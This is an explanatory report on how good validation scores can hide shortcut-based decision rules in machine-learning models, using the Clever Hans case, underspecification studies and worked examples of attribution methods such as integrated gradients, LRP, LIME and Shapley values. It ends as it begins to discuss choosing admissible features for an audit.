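# Detecting flawed reasoning behind good validation scores in machine-learning models using explanations

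## Why a good validation score can hide a bad decision rule

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to predict a label from an input. A developer who wants to tell benign from malignant skin lesions collects photographs with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the diagnoses as closely as possible. The developer doesn't specify which properties of a photograph matter. The trained model may rely on the shape and colour of the lesion, or on the ink that dermatologists put around lesions they already suspect. Either model can classify most photographs from the same clinic correctly, but the one that relies on ink is of little use on photographs without it.

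Ordinary performance figures do not distinguish these two models, so auditors look for other evidence of what a model's predictions depend on. Explanation methods provide some of this evidence by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to one prediction. Large attributions on the ink would give an auditor reason to suspect the model, and an experiment could then confirm or refute the suspicion.

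### What a validation score estimates

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, then use the validation data to compare candidate models and choose settings, such as when to stop training. They save the test data for a final evaluation, because the candidate that does best on the validation data may have done so partly by chance. Here, "validation score" means any summary figure, such as accuracy, computed on data kept out of training, whether the developer used those data for selection or for the final test.

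Suppose that examples come from a probability distribution P over pairs of an input X and a label Y. A model f has expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over P, where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss on n independent held-out examples estimates R(f), with a typical random deviation proportional to 1/√n. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this result as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The estimate is an average over P, so it does not measure the error on any particular kind of input or on data from any other distribution. It also does not identify the features that f used to produce its answers.

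### Clever Hans

The best-known example of right answers from a wrong rule is Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, calendar questions and spelling exercises with his hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the experiments that established how Hans got his answers.

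Pfungst's main idea was to alternate trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap out the number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

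Large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. Earlier blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He was right in 72% of those 39 trials, so anyone who counted them as "unseen" would have concluded that he needed no visual cue.

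Pfungst eventually found the cue in the questioners' movements. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Hans had the equivalent of an excellent validation score. He could answer questions he had never heard before, as long as they came from the usual source, a person who knew the answer and stood in view. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces how the name Clever Hans passed from animal psychology to models that rely on unintended cues, such as image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. Many papers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor. This report calls it a shortcut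 model and the cue a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no valid connection to the task.

### Where shortcuts come from and why models learn them

Whether a correlation between a feature and the label is valid depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues mark some input features as relevant to the intended task and call any correlation between the other features and the label spurious. In their running example, a classifier separates landbirds from waterbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often, so the background predicts the label even in a perfectly representative dataset. This correlation is spurious only because the user wants the bird classified by its own characteristics. If the user wanted it classified by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Other spurious correlations arise only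 from how the data was collected, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset carries one photographer's signature.

A model could in principle ignore the signature and learn to recognise the bird, but often it does not. One common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the predictive feature that is easiest to learn. A signature in a fixed corner is easier to learn than a beak in any pose. This explanation is incomplete, since Steinmann and colleagues also cite work in which models learned the spurious feature although it was no easier. Noise can also make the shortcut the better predictor in the data, if the relevant feature is blurred or ambiguous and the shortcut is clean. Very large models can memorise the few training examples that lack the shortcut, and then they can reduce the training error without learning the relevant feature.

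### A worked example

In an invented validation set of 200 images in two classes, A and B, most B images carry an agency's watermark and most A images do not. One candidate model follows the rule "B if watermarked, otherwise A". The other is a sound model that looks at the depicted object and is right 95% of the time in every group, where a group is a combination of class and watermark (present or absent).

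| Group | Images | Watermark rule: correct | Sound model: correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no watermark | 98 | 98 | 93.1 |
| A, watermark | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B, no watermark | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B, watermark | 98 | 98 | 93.1 |
| All | 200 | 196 (98%) | 190 (95%) |

A developer who selects by validation score would choose the watermark rule. The sound model is unlikely to beat it by luck, since its chance of getting more than 196 of these images right is below 1%. The sound model should do better on group accuracy, which is the accuracy within a single group. The watermark rule reaches 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its mean group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The sound model is expected to reach 95% on both measures.

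The rule's accuracy always equals the share of images on which watermark and class agree, which is 98% here. If that share drops below 95%, the sound model is more accurate. If the agency stops stamping its pictures, the rule answers "A" every time and is right on half of a balanced set. Training for accuracy on these data favours the shortcut even when a sound alternative is available, and combining the two cues doesn't help. On images where the two models disagree, the watermark is right 72% of the time (0.98 × 0.05 against 0.02 × 0.95), so the most accurate procedure on P that uses only the watermark and the sound model's prediction would follow the watermark in every case.

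Group accuracies are not a reliable remedy when a group has only two images. A model with true accuracy p gets both right with probability p², which is still 2.5% at p = 0.158, so the exact 95% interval for two out of two runs from about 16% to 100%. By the same calculation, a model that gets both wrong might have a true accuracy of 84%. Even the sound model has an almost one in five chance of missing at least one of the four unusual images, which would give it a worst-group accuracy of 50% or less. Delzer and Bender (2026) had this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, where scarce minority examples made their model selection unreliable.

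### Three causes of failure behind a good score

The watermark is an example of a shortcut that all splits share. A random split puts watermarked and unmarked images in the same proportions in the training, validation and test data. In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) list this as one reason the usual evaluation hides reliance on shortcuts. The ink around skin lesions is a real example. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the marks may reflect information the doctor had and the photograph lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor for those data has to use them. Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, on prompts that combine pictures and text. Shortcuts in the text alone gave high accuracy on tests from the training distribution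 but poor accuracy on others. A training method meant to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy on six tests from other distributions from 68.1% to 78.5%.

A shortcut of this kind does harm from the first day, since two images in every hundred already get the wrong answer. An input shift, by contrast, happens after validation, when the distribution or encoding of the inputs changes. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a software update reports a blood value in different units. The model may have used only legitimate features, and its score may have been justified at the time, but the score no longer describes how the model performs on the inputs it now gets. Shifts also expose shortcuts, as the end of the watermarking would, so the two are easy to confuse after a failure. Only monitoring during use can catch a shift that happens after validation.

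D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other settings. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early case counts grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine that difference but not β or D individually. Many pairs of values therefore fit the early curve equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

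For neural networks they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random elements of training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ordinary validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The seed also influenced how strongly a model relied on a shortcut. Among 100 language models that judged how similar two sentences are, scores on the standard test ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

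This spread distinguishes underspecification from a shortcut built into the data. If the data force every accurate model to use the shortcut, retraining should reproduce the same defect each time. Under underspecification, one of the candidate models may well be both accurate and sound, but the developer cannot identify it by its score.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, a manuscript under review, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying the starting parameters, the order of the training data and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), separately and together. They compared the highest-ranked features of pairs of models that had given the same answer to the same input. Models of similar accuracy could differ in those features, and on tabular data different starting parameters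 generally produced the least overlap. Pools with more near-equal models did not necessarily show more disagreement. The experiments used only ordinary test data, so they extend the earlier finding to the features that predictions appear to rely on, but do not measure whether the models fail on other kinds of data. The type of model also matters. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares well-performing models from several classes with well-performing decision trees. For one feature, most of the trees gave an importance near zero or near one, while many models in the mixed collection gave one between 0.25 and 0.6.

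### Why a larger random split does not help

If the developer used 20,000 images from the same agency instead of 200, the watermark rule would still score about 98%. The standard error would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.1, so the developer would choose the wrong model with more confidence. The extra images also wouldn't reveal the effect of an input shift, because they would all predate it.

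A larger validation sample does not fully resolve underspecification. It can rank models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point, and that ranking would help if the winner also did best elsewhere. But among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the ordinary score and accuracy on corrupted images, with confidence intervals that all included zero. For a larger network tested on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the rank correlation was 0.47. A developer who picked the top scorer there would gain something, but would have little assurance that it was the best model for those photographs. More images from P also cannot separate models whose true scores on P are equal.

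One benefit of a large split is that it can give a useful accuracy for each small group, provided that somebody has recorded which images carry a watermark. Among 20,000 images, each of these groups would contain about 200, which is enough for this purpose.

### What other checks add, and what they presuppose

Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, trains once for each part with that part held out, and averages the scores on the held-out parts. It uses every example for evaluation and reveals some of the variation between training runs. It also assumes that the examples are interchangeable and that future inputs will resemble them, so each fold repeats the 98-to-2 mixture and returns roughly 98%. A developer who knows where the images came from can instead hold out one agency or one hospital at a time, which exposes the shortcut if its relation to the label varies between sources.

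Repeating training with new seeds is an easy additional check. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports that test scores for five configurations of a disease detector spanned 1.54 percentage points, and that five runs of a single configuration varied enough to account for the whole span. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, in medical imaging, if two seeds of one model can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two designs is weak evidence that one design is better.

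Subgroup reporting would immediately expose the watermark rule, but somebody must first think of watermarks and then label every image as having one or not. Pathak and colleagues name labelled subgroups and large samples as the two requirements of subgroup reporting. To place the lower end of the exact 95% interval above 90%, a group must contain at least 36 images, all classified correctly. If the group makes up 1% of the data, that takes a random sample of about 3,600 images. Random variation in training adds to the variation from sampling. In the grape study, per-class figures varied appreciably more between seeds than the overall figure did. D'Amour and colleagues saw something similar in ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, some of which would have appeared to perform less evenly across skin types than others, although sampling noise could explain much of the variation.

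Data from another source can measure performance under a distribution other than P, which a random split cannot. Medical models are tested this way at outside hospitals. Such a test can reveal a shortcut only if the labels at the new site are correct and the shortcut is absent or reversed there. For example, pictures from a second agency that stamps the same class would confirm the 98%. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and found that they failed where strong spurious correlations defined the groups, but not where the same kind of test used ordinary categories as groups.

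A good average score on data from outside the training setting can also hide a bad decision rule. Across many models, higher accuracy on the original distribution tends to go with higher accuracy on outside data, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line. Researchers have often read this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that it can be an artefact of averaging over mixed outside examples. According to the MIT IMES article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to a second, and searched there for examples that the best models from the first setting tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out examples that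 were merely hard to classify. The remaining subsets were coherent in content, and the correlation broke down in them. Because the search looks for such subsets, it shows that they exist in common benchmarks but is weaker evidence of how often a given model will encounter them.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, describes earlier work that detects underspecification by comparing the explanations of several models from the same pipeline. This comparison needs neither group labels nor a second source. Disagreement suggests that the data do not determine a single decision rule, although Apicella and colleagues caution that differing attributions do not prove differing internal mechanisms. Agreement is harder to interpret because all the models could have learned the watermark, so someone still has to check where the attributions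 fall.

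## Computing what each input feature contributed

Before computing attributions, an auditor must choose which number to explain. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Most methods explain one class's score before this conversion. (Auditors can also attribute the loss to the features, which helps to detect input shifts.) The class score is f(x), for an input x with features x₁ to x_d. The attribution of feature i, written φᵢ, is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

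Saying that a feature raised or lowered a prediction implies a comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey attribution methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. Each method compares the input with something else, such as a blank image, a slightly altered copy or the average of the data, and changing the comparison can change the attributions for the same model and prediction.

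A small invented model shows the differences. It scores skin photographs for malignancy using two features, each present (1) or absent (0): a suspicious lesion and a clinic's tag. The score is 1 × lesion + 3 × tag, so the model relies mostly on the tag, which is a shortcut. Each feature is present in half of the images, independently of the other, so the mean score is 2. The image to explain has a tag and no lesion, and its score is 3.

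### Gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In the example, this sensitivity is 3 for the tag and 1 for the lesion, and it would be the same for an image with neither. To get each feature's contribution to this particular score, auditors often multiply the gradient by the feature's value. This product, called gradient × input, is 3 for the tag and 0 for the absent lesion, which adds up to the score of 3. For nonlinear models, the sum generally does not match the score.

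Computing gradients takes only one forward pass, which produces the score, and one backward pass, which uses the same procedure as training. The auditor needs access to the model's internals, and the model must be differentiable. This excludes decision trees because their output changes in jumps.

The gradient's main weakness appears where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though it alone raised the score from 0 to 1. For the same reason, an auditor could miss a tag so prominent that a fainter one would have given the same score.

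### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by averaging gradients along a path. The auditor chooses a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information, and changes it into the real input x along a straight line. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For the function that levels off, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the score.

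The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ as α increases. Integrating that rate over the path gives the total change in the score, and the integral of each term is the attribution for that feature.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the difference it should equal, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the two agree and adding points if they don't. The method needs the same access to the model as an ordinary gradient and requires one gradient calculation per point.

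In the running example, the tag contributes 3 and the lesion contributes 0 when the reference has neither feature. If the reference is the average image, with both features at ½, the tag contributes (1 − ½) × 3 = 1.5 and the lesion contributes (0 − ½) × 1 = −0.5. The lesion's contribution is negative because its value in this image is below the average. Both sets of contributions are correct relative to the reference used.

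The traditional reference for images is black. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still gives a black image as its example of an uninformative reference with a near-zero score. But with this reference, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel in the input, so those pixels can never appear on the map, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out.

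Suppose a model detects a tag by the contrast between dark letters and a pale background. Its score is 3 × max(0, b − t), where b is the brightness of the background and t the brightness of the letters, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black letters on white give a score of 3. A black reference attributes 0 to the letters and 3 to the background, while a white reference attributes 3 to the letters and 0 to the background. Both references have a score of 0, and both sets of attributions add up to 3, so neither of the usual checks reveals a problem. With the black reference, an auditor might still recognise the outline of printed letters in the relevance map. But if the model had detected a black ruler or a patch of dark ink, the map would highlight the adjacent skin, and the auditor could conclude that the model was examining the skin.

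Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They also report earlier work in which most features had opposite signs under a zero reference and a mean reference. A map computed with a blurred reference can miss a large, smooth cue because the cue is still present in the blurred image. Computing the map with at least two references of different brightness is safer. Another option is expected gradients, which averages over many references drawn from the data.

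For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a reference in which every word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) is zero. No real sentence looks like this, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, most of the credit went to sensible phrases such as "how many". But the name "charles" got credit for a yes/no prediction, which the researchers listed among the undesirable correlations the method exposed.

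### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and divides the score among the network's units, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. A unit's relevance is its share of the score. Suppose that unit j has relevance Rⱼ and that unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to it, typically the activation of i times the connecting weight. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, give the redistribution rule as

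Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Each unit's relevance is divided among the units in the layer below in proportion to the input it received from each. These fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer (conservation of relevance), and the relevances of the input features add up to f(x).

A small network computes the example's score as h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(lesion + tag) and h₂ = ReLU(tag) are its two hidden units. For the image with only a tag, both hidden units equal 1, and their relevances are 1 and 2. All of their input came from the tag, so the tag's relevance is 3 and the lesion's is 0. If the image also had a lesion, the score would be 4, and each hidden unit would have a relevance of 2. The first unit's relevance would be split equally between lesion and tag, and the second's would all go to the tag, for a total of 1 for the lesion and 3 for the tag.

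The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit received +5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into +50 and −49. Practitioners therefore use variants such as the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the two shares become +25 and −24.5, and half of the relevance disappears. The αβ-rule, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) analyses in detail, divides each positive contribution by the sum of the positive ones and each negative contribution by the sum of the negative ones, then multiplies the results by α and −β. This preserves the total relevance if α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the shares are +2 and −1, and with α = 1 and β = 0, they are +1 and 0. Constant terms inside the network, called biases, can also absorb relevance, so conservation is often only approximate. A report of LRP results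 should name the rule used, because the choice of rule changes the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input, because the calculation depends on how the network is built. This matters less when an auditor applies the same rules to many images with one fixed network than when the auditor compares maps from different networks. Sarpong and Commey report that LRP's ε-rule reduces to gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases.

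Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many image models, need further rules. *Playing the Network Backward* traces the difficulty to layer normalisation, which rescales a unit's inputs using their own mean and variance, and attention, which combines parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. Both break conservation. Some rules treat the normalisation statistics and attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

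LRP requires one forward and one backward pass. The auditor needs the model's weights and activations, and a suitable rule for every kind of layer. Rules also exist for models other than neural networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, trained to recognise horses. For some horse pictures, the relevance was concentrated on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures contained such a tag. A neural network trained for the same task also had excellent test accuracy, but its relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider. The same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups large numbers of relevance maps by similarity.

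### LIME's local linear fit

Auditors often have no access to a model's internals, for example when a vendor sells only its predictions. They can still use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which only requires submitting inputs and reading the scores. Unlike the gradient methods, LIME finds the simple linear formula that best reproduces the model's behaviour near the input being explained.

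The procedure first divides the input into parts, such as table columns, words or patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies, each keeping some parts and replacing the rest. A list z records which parts a copy keeps (1) and which it replaces (0). After obtaining the model's score for every copy, LIME fits a linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

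where x_z is the altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises formulas with many terms. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions.

In the example, let "replacing" a feature mean drawing its value at random from the data. The average scores are then as follows.

| Kept from the image | Redrawn at random | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tag and lesion | 2 |
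| Tag (present) | Lesion | 3.5 |
| Lesion (absent) | Tag | 1.5 |
| Tag and lesion | Nothing | 3 |

Without the penalty, the formula 2 + 1.5 × z_tag − 0.5 × z_lesion reproduces all four averages exactly, whatever the weights. The weights matter when features interact. Suppose the score is 4 if tag and lesion are both present and 0 otherwise, the image has both, and replacing a feature removes it. With equal weights on the four possible copies, both coefficients are 2. If the copy without either feature gets almost no weight, both coefficients approach 4. LIME's coefficients therefore depend on how the auditor chooses to define "near".

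LIME has to run the model on every altered copy of the input, often about a thousand per explained input. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues note that the neighbourhood to explore grows with the number of pixels, so users normally replace whole patches. They also point out that the copies may all lie in a region where the score has levelled off, and LIME then misses the feature just as a gradient would.

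### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between the score and its average. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in a set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of other features and |S| is the number of features in it. The weights have a simple meaning. Reveal the features one at a time in random order, and record how much the score changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

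The four averages in the table above are the values of v for the example. If the tag comes first, the score rises from 2 to 3.5 and then falls to 3 when the lesion's absence becomes known. If the lesion comes first, the score falls from 2 to 1.5 and then rises to 3. Both orders give the tag +1.5 and the lesion −0.5, which add up to the difference between the score of 3 and the mean of 2. Integrated gradients gave the same numbers with the average image as reference. For an additive score like this one, the result depends on the comparison, not on which of the two methods is used.

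Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently for other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ the full credit of 1 because it is the smaller value along the straight path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½ because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective". Both methods have roots in the theory of cost sharing, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies integrated gradients with a cost-sharing rule called Aumann–Shapley.

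The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. For a given v, they are the only attributions that satisfy four conditions: the attributions add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two payoffs are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The theorem does not determine v, and the choice of v can decide whether a shortcut shows up in the attributions.

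An exact calculation requires v for every subset of features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and the number doubles with each additional feature. SHAP, a widely used family of methods and software, makes the calculation practical. One of its methods, KernelSHAP, uses LIME's regression with weights chosen so that fitting it to all possible masks gives the exact Shapley values. In practice it uses only a sample of the masks, so the result is an estimate. Like LIME, it needs only the model's scores.

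TreeSHAP is a fast, exact method for models made of decision trees, but the auditor needs access to the trees themselves. Each path to a leaf tests only a few features, so many subsets of features lead to the same calculation. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks how all the subsets divide at every branch, without listing them. The work grows in proportion to T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves and a depth of D. With 1,000 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 2.3 million steps, whereas 100 features have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

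In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) used TreeSHAP on a tree model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton would admit. They preferred SHAP to LIME for its mathematical guarantees and because they could combine individual patients' attributions into a measure of a feature's overall importance. The guarantees concern how the attributions add up and don't establish that the model had good reasons for its predictions.

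### What it means for a feature to be absent

In the running example, the tag and the lesion are independent, but real shortcuts are usually correlated with the legitimate features.

Now suppose that the score is 3 × tag, so the model doesn't use the lesion, and that the tag and lesion both appear in half of the images and neither appears in the rest. For an image with both, the score is 3 and the mean score is 1.5, which leaves 1.5 to distribute between the two features. There are two common ways to define the score when only the lesion is known.

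| Known features | Conditional score | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tag | 3 | 3 |
| Lesion | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tag and lesion | 3 | 3 |
| **Shapley value of tag** | **0.75** | **1.5** |
| **Shapley value of lesion** | **0.75** | **0** |

The conditional version averages the score over images that share the known features. Every image with a lesion also has a tag, so knowing about the lesion is as informative as knowing about the tag, and the two features share the credit equally. The interventional version keeps the lesion fixed and draws the tag from the whole dataset, which gives an average score of 1.5. Revealing the lesion doesn't change the average, so the lesion gets no credit.

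An auditor who used the conditional version would give the lesion half of the credit and so underestimate the model's reliance on the tag. If the score were instead 3 × lesion, the conditional version would give the tag 0.75, making a sound model look flawed.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to an unused input even when it is imperfectly correlated with a used one. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that returns its first input and ignores a second, which agrees with the first with some probability. The second input's interventional value is always 0. If the two inputs agree 90% of the time and both equal 1 in the case being explained, the conditional version gives the second input 0.2 of the 0.5 to be divided between them.

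Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds for the interventional version and against the conditional definition used in the original justification of SHAP. The opposing argument is that the interventional version needs scores for combinations that never occur, such as an image with a lesion and no tag in the example. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counts such out-of-distribution inputs as a serious problem. It also reports a defence of the conditional version, which is that a feature's information about the prediction is worth measuring even if the model never uses the feature directly.

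The conditional version is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know which facts about a patient predict the model's output. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know which inputs the model uses, and the interventional version is better for that. The model will also receive images of lesions without tags in practice if the clinic stops tagging its pictures. The interventional version can still be misleading when a combination of inputs is physically impossible, because training gives no assurance about how the model behaves on such inputs.

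TreeSHAP has an interventional version, which uses a reference dataset, and a path-dependent version, which estimates missing features from the training examples that went down each branch. The two can disagree when features are correlated, so the auditor should check which one the software uses. "Interventional" here refers only to changes in the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the term "causal Shapley values" for methods that also include real-world cause and effect among the features.

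### Choosing a method

Recent comparisons give some guidance, although several come from researchers proposing their own method. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on artificial tables with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the label. For each row, he compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking implied by the formula that generated the data. When the formula was linear, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.70 for LIME, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. When the formula depended on interactions between features, the correlation was 0.47 for SHAP, 0.43 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for LIME. For a test set of 1,000 rows, SHAP took about 33 seconds, LIME 15, integrated gradients 2, and gradient × input 0.01.

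These correlations may understate how well the methods describe the networks, because the true ranking came from the formula and a network with 84% accuracy may have learned something else, such as relying on irrelevant columns. Katakam's own method had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks. On two real datasets, where he removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model, all the methods performed about equally well.

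For images, *Playing the Network Backward* reports that its adaptation of the αβ-rule located objects better than all the methods it was compared with on a vision transformer. Localisation is an awkward criterion for an audit, because if a model relies on a tag in the image, a correct map should highlight the tag instead of the object and would score badly. *Feature salience* (2026) tested integrated gradients and two LRP rules on watermarked images, and warns that explanations depend more on how visually salient a feature is than on how useful it is for the task.

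*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP becomes computationally demanding on long texts. Gradient × input needs much less computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as integrated gradients with a single step, so it keeps the weakness where scores level off. For transformers, some evidence from another field favours LRP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of their attributions and measured the effect on the models' output. LRP was the most faithful method for every model tested. Integrated gradients came close in one comparison, with 1.16 against 1.20 and 1.28 for two sets of LRP rules, but in another they scored −1.58 against 4.95 and 5.14.

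Agreement among several attribution methods can't replace an experiment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) examined internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found that attribution methods agreed strongly with one another but poorly with the measured effects of changing those features.

| Data and access | Reasonable first choice | What to fix and report | Basis for the choice |
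|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, tree model | Interventional TreeSHAP | Reference dataset | Exact and fast; the default that Sarpong and Commey recommend |
| Tabular, neural network | SHAP; integrated gradients if time is short | Reference data, number of samples or steps | Katakam: SHAP ahead of integrated gradients on all three artificial tasks, but about 16 times slower |
| Tabular, scores only | KernelSHAP; LIME if the model is close to linear | Replacement values, number of copies | Katakam: LIME good on the linear task, poor on the others (KernelSHAP not tested) |
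| Images, full access | Integrated gradients with at least two references, or LRP | References or LRP rules | Black references hide black cues; *Playing the Network Backward* favours an LRP variant for transformers, judged by localisation |
| Images, scores only | LIME on patches | Patch size, replacement colour | Cost; no gradients available |
| Text, full access | LRP with transformer rules, or integrated gradients | LRP rules, or reference embedding and steps | Indirect: the comparison on single-cell models used gene data |
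| Long text, full access | LRP, or gradient × input for a quick first look | Unit of text (word or passage) | Cost, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* notes for SHAP |

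## Deciding which features a model may rely on

An attribution of 3 for the clinic's tag measures how much the tag contributed to a malignancy score. To call that contribution a flaw, an auditor also has to judge which features the task permits. It is safer to decide this before looking at any explanations, because people can justify almost any relevance map once they have seen it. For example, they can defend a map that highlights the water behind a duck by pointing out that ducks live on water.

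The auditor therefore starts with a written list of admissible, forbidden and doubtful features. For the skin photographs, the shape and colour of the lesion are admissible, and the tag and the ink are forbidden. The patient's age would be doubtful if one clinic treated mostly children, because age affects the risk of cancer but would also reveal where the photograph came from.

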